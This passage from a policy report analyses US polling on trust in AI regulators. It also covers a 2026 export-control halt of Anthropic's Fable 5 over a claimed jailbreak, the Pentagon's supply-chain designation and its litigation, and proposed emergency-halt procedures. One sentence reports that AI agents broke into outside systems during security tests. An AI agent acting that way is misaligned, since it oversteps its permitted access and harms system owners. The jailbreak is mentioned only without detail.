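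Other measures have changed more. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes towards AI improved for two years but cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about half of Republicans.

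Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little and 8% too much (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said too little in the centre's spring survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

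It is harder to tell how many of these people would support a halt, because the closest questions are about pausing AI development in general, not withdrawing a product that people already use. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of people chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Earlier in September, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The published answers to Politico's question don't include slowing down, so many of the 48% may have wanted that instead.

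### Confidence in the government and in the companies

The best figures on trust come from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Pew's 2024 results. The table gives the share of adults with "not too much" or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
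|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The average for the government rose by only five points, but the parties switched positions. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, under President Biden, and Democrats were more doubtful by 13 points in 2026, under President Trump. Many people probably answered with the president in mind. An earlier Pew question, worded differently, fits this explanation. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Much of the reversal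 had therefore happened before the government's actions on AI in 2026.

When people judge a regulator by their view of the president, average trust can stay steady even as the people who trust the regulator change. Fox News reported in January 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share largely unchanged since 2023. Pew's figures suggest that the people who lacked faith in 2023 and in 2026 were largely different.

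The average for companies didn't change, but a party gap opened there too, from one point to 12. Quinnipiac later found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. The 15-point difference from Pew's 59% isn't evidence that trust fell between February and September, because Pew asked about companies acting responsibly and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. People also doubt the companies' intentions. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage the use of AI, and large majorities named gaining power for themselves and replacing human workers. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is doubt about benevolence, and a developer can't do much to reduce it by showing that its safeguards work.

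### Why people want rules from a regulator they doubt

Pew's February survey and Annenberg's spring survey began on the same day. In one, 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, and in the other, 65% said it had done too little. These shares add up to 132%, so if both samples represent the country, at least 32% of Americans held both opinions.

The opinions are compatible, because people who answer "too little" are already criticizing the government. Two thirds of the adults in CBS's May poll thought that government policy would certainly or probably not make sure people use AI appropriately. A teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that the president was letting companies "do whatever they want". Someone like her has low confidence in the government because it has not acted, and a sudden order against an AI company might raise that confidence. Someone who thinks officials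 choose their targets for political reasons would give Pew the same answer, but the order would confirm their doubts.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and that this leads to wider calls for government restrictions. People can want these restrictions without thinking highly of the current government.

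Navigator found that independent experts outside both government and the industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. An independent scientific or ethics review board also ranked first in Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February for a technology policy think tank. But only 22% chose the board, compared with 14% each for the military and the AI companies, and 25% weren't sure whom to trust. An independent reviewer of halts would start with more public trust than a government department, but not with the trust of most people.

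In a December 2025 poll, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of registered voters said the tech industry should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The president, the option with the least support, issued the June order through a cabinet secretary.

### How the choice of answers changes the result

In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better. The Democrats got 51% and the Republicans 46%, so 97% named a party. NBC News had polled 1,000 registered voters on the same subject between 27 February and 3 March. The Washington Times (2026) summarised the NBC result as trust in neither party. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports 20% for the Republicans, 19% for the Democrats and 33% for neither.

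Opinion can't have changed that much in seven weeks. Fox apparently made voters pick a side, while NBC let them reject both. The Associated Press poll in October also let people reject both, and about 4 in 10 did. Fox's question is reasonable for predicting votes, but it makes a public that mostly trusts nobody appear to trust one side. A poll that asked whether people believed Anthropic or the Commerce Department about the June jailbreak, with no third option, would mislead in the same way.

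### Polls on the Pentagon dispute

Pollsters did ask about Anthropic's other big conflict with the administration. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to give the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

In Morning Consult's poll, taken during the ultimatum, 47% of adults considered penalising Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, which means many of them formed an opinion as they answered. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) describes a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the Pentagon had formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Of those voters,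 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% weren't sure.

The two polls have similar totals, but their Republican respondents answered very differently. In Morning Consult's survey, Republicans who knew of the dispute split almost evenly, with 44% calling a penalty necessary and 39% calling it overreach. In Change Research's, 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. Two weeks of events separated the polls, and their samples differed. I would still attribute much of the difference to the questions, because Change Research asked people to choose between a company and a named member of Trump's cabinet, while Morning Consult asked whether a penalty was justified.

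These results don't apply to the June dispute. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic defended limits on its models and the government wanted fewer of them. In June, the government said the limits had failed and Anthropic said they were good enough. A cautious person could therefore have consistently supported Anthropic in March and the Commerce Department in June.

### What nobody measured in June

None of these surveys asked about the June order, and none measured trust in Anthropic or the Commerce Department shortly before and shortly after it. Publication dates can be misleading. On 17 June, five days after the order, Pew released its finding that 67% lacked confidence in the government, but the interviews were from February. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans on the day of the order, but had questioned them in November and December 2025.

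Annenberg's surveys come nearest to a before-and-after comparison, because 1,241 people answered both in the spring and in the summer.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 points (−2.8 to +2.9) |
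| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The survey could detect a large shift, since it detected one on data centres. It showed no sign of a backlash against regulation in general, which one might have expected if much of the public had seen the order as overreach. The comparison can't show more than that, because Annenberg asked how much the government had done, not whether people trusted it.

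Annenberg happened to survey half of its summer sample from 16 to 28 June, while Fable 5 was switched off, and the other half from 7 to 19 July, after it returned. Each half has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a difference between them would have to reach about 7 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

An effect that large was unlikely in the whole population. In February, 6% of adults told Pew that they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Even if the order had turned all of those Claude users against the government, the national figure would have moved by 6 points at most. At that rate, about 80 of the 1,320 people in Annenberg's summer sample would be Claude users, too few to analyse separately. The people with the most reason to react, such as developers, security staff and foreign customers, are an even smaller group.

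Polls therefore don show whether the order lowered trust in the government or in Anthropic, raised it, or had no effect. The flat averages don't rule out harm, because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats would cancel out.

### Other events in the same months

Comparing polls from early 2026 with polls from the autumn doesn't solve the problem, because too much else happened in between. Over the summer, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during security tests. These disclosures could have lowered trust in developers and made the June order look wiser in hindsight. Quinnipiac's September interviews followed what the pollsters called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so its 74% figure is a poor measure of the effect of anything that happened in June.

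In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all backed a slower pace that month. Some people will have trusted the executives more for their candour, and others less for continuing to build something they call dangerous, so it is unclear whether trust rose or fell overall.

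Fear of job losses is older and more widespread. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of Americans feared losing jobs to AI, and this was the most common fear in every state. Such fears can lower trust in AI companies even when people think the models are as safe as before.

Data centres were an issue in major races in the November midterm elections. Just before the vote, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported that distrust of Big Tech crossed party lines. Campaigns remind people of their party loyalties, and AI had become another reason to criticise the president. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

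Trust in the government was also falling on subjects unrelated to AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, published in September 2026, found that the public trusted federal information less than in 2024 across a range of major issues. To isolate the effect of an AI halt, a pollster would need to ask about other agencies too, and count only the part of any fall in trust that was specific to the AI regulator.

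### Opinion outside the United States

There is much less recent polling on trust in AI regulators outside the United States. Americans seem unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. But people who are less concerned about AI don't necessarily have more trust in its regulators.

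In other democracies too, more people want AI regulation than trust their government to carry it out, at least in older data. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. The share of people confident in their government's ability to regulate AI was 45% in Britain, 47% in Japan and 49% in the United States, but 60% in Singapore, 70% in India and 86% in China. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government to a pollster, so the 86% could be too high. The study is from February 2023, before any government had blocked a major chatbot.

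Since the June order came from Washington, a useful poll in allied countries would also ask separately about trust in the American government.

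## What the law requires before a government halts a product

Most Americans want more AI regulation but don't trust the government to provide it, so the legal limits on officials who halt a model matter. The law behind the June 2026 order places few limits on them. Howard Lutnick used export controls, which let him restrict one company immediately and without a hearing, and no court ever ruled on whether he had used them correctly. Courts issued conflicting rulings on an earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under procurement law.

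### The provisions Lutnick cited

Export controls usually work through published rules, in which the Commerce Department lists an item and states where it may not go without a licence, often after inviting comments. An "is informed" letter skips these steps. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that June was the first known time the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

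Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets the government send a company a letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in those countries. This wording probably explains why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence and "diversion" while David Sacks was telling the public about a jailbreak.

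The regulation fits the order badly, because Lutnick cut off every foreign national in the world, not just users linked to those countries' intelligence services. He could have argued that spies work through front companies in friendly countries. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It looks like a better fit because it allows interim controls, such as a letter to one company, but it covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, confirmed in July that the order had gone through no interagency review. To rely on this provision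 in court, the government would therefore have had to show that an earlier process had already identified models like Fable 5.

Neither provision requires much procedure once it applies. Under § 744.22 an official can give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days. The official doesn't have to show the company any evidence or set an end date for the restriction. A company can generally appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, who in June was Kessler himself, but the restriction stays in force unless he suspends it.

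The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision as unreasonable or unexplained. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or claimed a power they didn't have, but it is much less likely to get a judge to consider whether the decision made sense. Lutnick could therefore have failed most of the six tests for a halt without breaking any procedural rule.

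### Whether using a model counts as an export

The biggest legal doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

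The government might instead have wanted to control the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of a model's output. But it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if the company's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

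The broadest option is to treat any use of the model as an export. Rozenshtein doubts that current law goes this far, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. This isn't conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubtful points of law.

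Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible. His opinion carries some weight because he had filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the Pentagon dispute and so was unlikely to be looking for reasons to support the government. But Bloomberg published the letter a day later, and it weakened the most promising theory, the one about answers, because Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement on the two models themselves and had not mentioned particular outputs.

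To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that using Fable 5 is not a release, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

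The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed export rules don't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The analogy works well for someone who asks Fable 5 a few questions a day and less well for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts, but a rule aimed at such laboratories would not need to cut off everyone else.

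The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. It is hard to argue that the company has disseminated the model if users never receive it.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June after its programmers in Canada lost access. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political significance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes that doctrine as central to the Supreme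 Court's February decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Legion dropped the case days after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Anthropic, which knew far more about the facts, had not joined the suit. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

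A halt that lasts under three weeks can easily end before a judge considers it, which leaves the government with whatever power it claimed. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports, "including deemed export", but he did not withdraw the legal theory behind the requirement.

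### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began asking Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

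Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

In March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* recounts her preliminary finding that the record strongly suggested the government's stated reasons were a pretext. In her final ruling on 27 August, she held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing the Constitution required, and misapplied the procurement law.

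Lin's ruling shows how a hearing can correct a government's misunderstanding. The government's whole written analysis was a four-page memorandum, finished after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't do this, because the military's copies of Claude don't change once installed, Anthropic has no access to them, and the department tests every new version before using it. Lin concluded that Anthropic could "readily" have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

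Secrecy did not excuse the government's failure to ask the company first. Lin observed that the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so nothing in it was too sensitive to show the company beforehand.

After the government stopped defending the technical claim, its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, even if doing so makes officials doubt the supplier. She also found that officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. An under secretary told Anthropic just after the designation that a deal was very close, and the White House later discussed how to use Mythos.

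The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was a "relatively contained risk" compared with judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the majority's reasoning.

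| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product, even without bad intent |
| Less drastic measures | Hegseth merely asserted that none would work | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over reviewing each system |
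| Hearing | Required beforehand, because nothing was urgent | Afterwards was enough, because the government needed to act quickly |
| Motive | Punishment for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains why Anthropic could be a risk under one and not the other. The rulings also differ partly in scope, since Lin was judging a government-wide ban as well as Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. But the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted and whether they were in a hurry. People can therefore cite Lin to support their existing distrust of the administration, or the appeals court to support distrust of Anthropic.

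The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review article, the majority's reading could cover a software supplier simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

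On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, and Lin's injunction still blocks the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the government "only had to win once" to create legal risk for contractors that use Claude.

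### How far judges should defer to security officials

Judges have good reasons to leave most security decisions to officials. The evidence may come from an informant whose life depends on secrecy, or from fragments that make sense only to someone who has followed a foreign intelligence service for years. Officials often have to predict what an enemy will do next, and trials are poorly suited to testing predictions. If officials wait too long, the damage may be permanent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that this applies to AI models because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. Voters can also remove a president whose officials misjudge a threat, but they cannot remove a federal judge.

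The government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that judicial deference is "at its apex" in predictive security assessments, according to Law & Crime. Loveless, an export lawyer, applies similar reasoning to the June order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Loveless finds the government's case persuasive on this reading.

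These reasons to respect expert judgement apply only if an expert made one. The Just Security essay bases its argument on two Supreme Court cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the court largely deferred to the president's security reasons for restricting entry to the country. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected an official's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed the explanation was contrived. The essay reconciles the rulings through three questions: whether officials made an operational judgement or imposed a penalty, whether the penalty fits the danger, and whether the record supports the reasons they gave.

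Judges can often answer these questions without technical knowledge. In the June case, Kessler told Congress that CAISI had done the analysis behind the order. A judge could have reviewed that analysis privately and checked whether CAISI finished it before Lutnick sent the letter. If so, the judge would have had good reason to defer to CAISI's conclusions about the jailbreak. If the testing began afterwards, Lutnick might still have been right to act, but he could not have claimed deference based on expertise he hadn't yet used.

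Justice Clarence Thomas objected in the census case that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith. Limiting judges to the written record reduces this problem, but it also favors officials who are careful about what they write down, so judges will catch a careless pretext more often than a well-documented one. Trump and Hegseth announced their motives on social media, which few future officials will do. Even with those statements, Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority interpreted much the same events differently.

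Both courts were also slow. Lin issued her first injunction within weeks, but her final ruling took six months and the D.C. Circuit's took nearly seven. By comparison, Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks.

### Two systems with fixed steps

*Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the June order in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts the order with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To reject a drug, the FDA must cite a ground listed in its statute, explain its decision in detail in writing and allow an appeal. The clinical hold, the FDA's power to stop a drug trial, is an even closer comparison because the FDA may have to use it quickly and on incomplete evidence.

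Grounds for a hold under the FDA's regulation, 21 C.F.R. § 312.42, include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. Officials must try to resolve the problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. They can order a hold by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days. When the company submits a complete response, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why not. The company can also appeal to more senior officials.

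The FDA does much of this in confidence. It normally doesn't disclose that a trial application exists unless the company has already done so, but it must tell the company which information led to the hold. A security agency could do the same with a jailbreak. One weakness of a hold is that it has no expiry date, so a company that can't satisfy the FDA may wait indefinitely. A hold also stops a product still in trials, while the June order took away one that customers were already using.

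The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power much closer to the one Lutnick exercised. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is worded as a request, but if the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them in June. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change this date.

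Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights set out in the EU's older law on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must also give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

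The act's weakness is that it sets a vaguer condition for the Commission's most drastic power, withdrawing or recalling a model, than for demanding safety improvements. To demand improvements after evaluating a model, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and depends only on the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The act also leaves national security to member states, so a European government could still halt a model under a security law with fewer safeguards.

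### Proposals for an American blocking power

Congress has not given any agency a specific power to block the release of an AI model. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing, and one clause stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two new models. The clause limited only that section of the order and left export law alone, so the requirement did not strictly contradict it. But a developer who read the clause as a statement of policy would have felt misled.

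Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project think tank, proposes a statutory agency built on CAISI. If it received a credible report of an acute threat, it would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim against what it already knew about the model. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written determination backed by independent validation within 30 days. Courts could review the result. The agency could also choose a milder remedy, such as a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, or access limited to approved customers.

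| Test | US export letter | FDA clinical hold | EU AI Act | Rasser's emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None required | Discussion first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Up to 72 hours of checks before an order |
| Threshold | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | Listed grounds | "Necessary and appropriate" | Credible and acute threat |
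| Reasons | No detail required | In writing within 30 days | Exact grounds | In writing within 30 days |
| Evidence | No right to see it | Specific information behind the hold | General EU right to see one's own file | Independent validation and unclassified findings |
| Reply | Appeal within the department | Response and appeal within the FDA | Before, or soon after in an emergency; EU courts | Review by courts |
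| Review date | None | None | Prompt review if there was no prior hearing | Order lapses if the agency misses its deadline |

Rasser's deadline is too long for a case like June's, when Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks. Under his plan, the shutdown could have ended before the agency had to justify it in writing. His milder remedies might have helped more, since the agency could have ordered a patch without taking the model away from everyone.

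Hoefer identifies a further gap, the lack of a published standard linking test results to consequences. He describes two possible standards. A government could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what attackers can already get, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, whatever rival models can do. This choice was central to the June dispute, in which Anthropic pointed to rival models and officials pointed to the power of Mythos. Hoefer warns that agencies will drift towards the broader standard because it is easier to apply, as they don't have to keep testing every competing model.

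Congress could avoid that drift by writing the comparison with rival models into the law. An agency could then issue an emergency order against a model with a new and dangerous capability, but would normally use a milder remedy for a model that only matched its rivals. It could still restrict several equally dangerous models at once, as long as it treated them alike.

In June, days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei wrote that government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds that it presents "unacceptable risks". He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", a phrase Rozenshtein quotes. He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, calling for compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to stop risky training. He also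 suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators that a smaller rival might not, and rules designed by its own chief executive are likely to resemble what it already does. But the plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which would be expensive for the company. Whether the plan would protect large companies depends mostly on details such as who it covers, who pays for the tests and who chooses the evaluators.

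Rasser argues that a system in which results depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number" is more open to capture than a statutory agency, and he cites Amazon's private report to the government in June. His remedies include fixed terms for the agency's leaders, several competing evaluators, and public funding instead of industry fees. These would help prevent capture by companies but do less to stop a president determined to punish one, so he also wants court review.

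Most of Amodei's November measures would take effect before a model's public release. They might reveal a flaw earlier, but a government would still need a procedure for a jailbreak discovered three days after launch.

### An emergency order that could earn trust

Such a procedure can let officials act within hours, as long as the order expires soon unless they justify it again. Two weeks would be a reasonable limit. It would have given Anthropic and the government time to run the important tests in June, and customers could plan around an interruption that short. To renew the order, officials should have to present evidence gathered since they issued it. Repeating the original suspicion should not be enough, because each clean test weakens it. Without this condition, officials could keep renewing the order on the same grounds.

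The developer should get the full reasons in confidence on the first day. If the problem is a jailbreak, its engineers need to know the technique to fix it. Disclosure is harder if officials suspect that a foreign agent works at the company, because telling its executives might warn the suspect. The law could then let officials withhold that part of the reasons from the company but not from the reviewer, and a lawyer with security clearance could argue the company's side. The public would get a short statement of the type of danger, the test the model failed and the date the order ends.

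Courts can review a government's action quickly even when the evidence is secret. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court normally hears only the government's side, which is a serious weakness. A court reviewing an AI halt could hear the developer too, because the developer already knows about the order.

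The reviewer would need technical help and independence from the department that issued the order. A judge could appoint an expert to repeat the key test on the halted model and its closest rivals. The judge could then confirm the order, lift it or narrow it, for example by letting approved security teams keep their access. Announcing only the result and the reasons that can safely be made public would still give people much of the information they lacked in June.

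Customers also need a way to be heard. Legion had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, yet it said that losing access threatened its survival. A reviewer who hears only from the government and the developer may underestimate the harm to customers, especially if the developer is negotiating for its own future and is reluctant to complain.

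## Testing AI models before release, in secret and in public

Thorough testing before launch should make emergency orders rarer by finding dangers that would otherwise be missed until too late. The US government set up a system for such testing during 2026. Officials have kept almost all of the system secret, including its legal basis, even though publishing the legal basis would not help a hacker.

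### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to write a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and then to the public.

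The benchmark measures only hacking, so the system might miss a model that was dangerous mainly because of the information it could provide about biological viruses. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre CAISI, helps to design the system, but it isn't among the offices the NSA director must consult about a particular model.

The order has a clause ruling out a mandatory licence. It also has a standard closing clause that stops anyone from enforcing it in court, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can dispute the assessment but has no right of appeal under the order.

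### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The arrangement was nominally voluntary, but in late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

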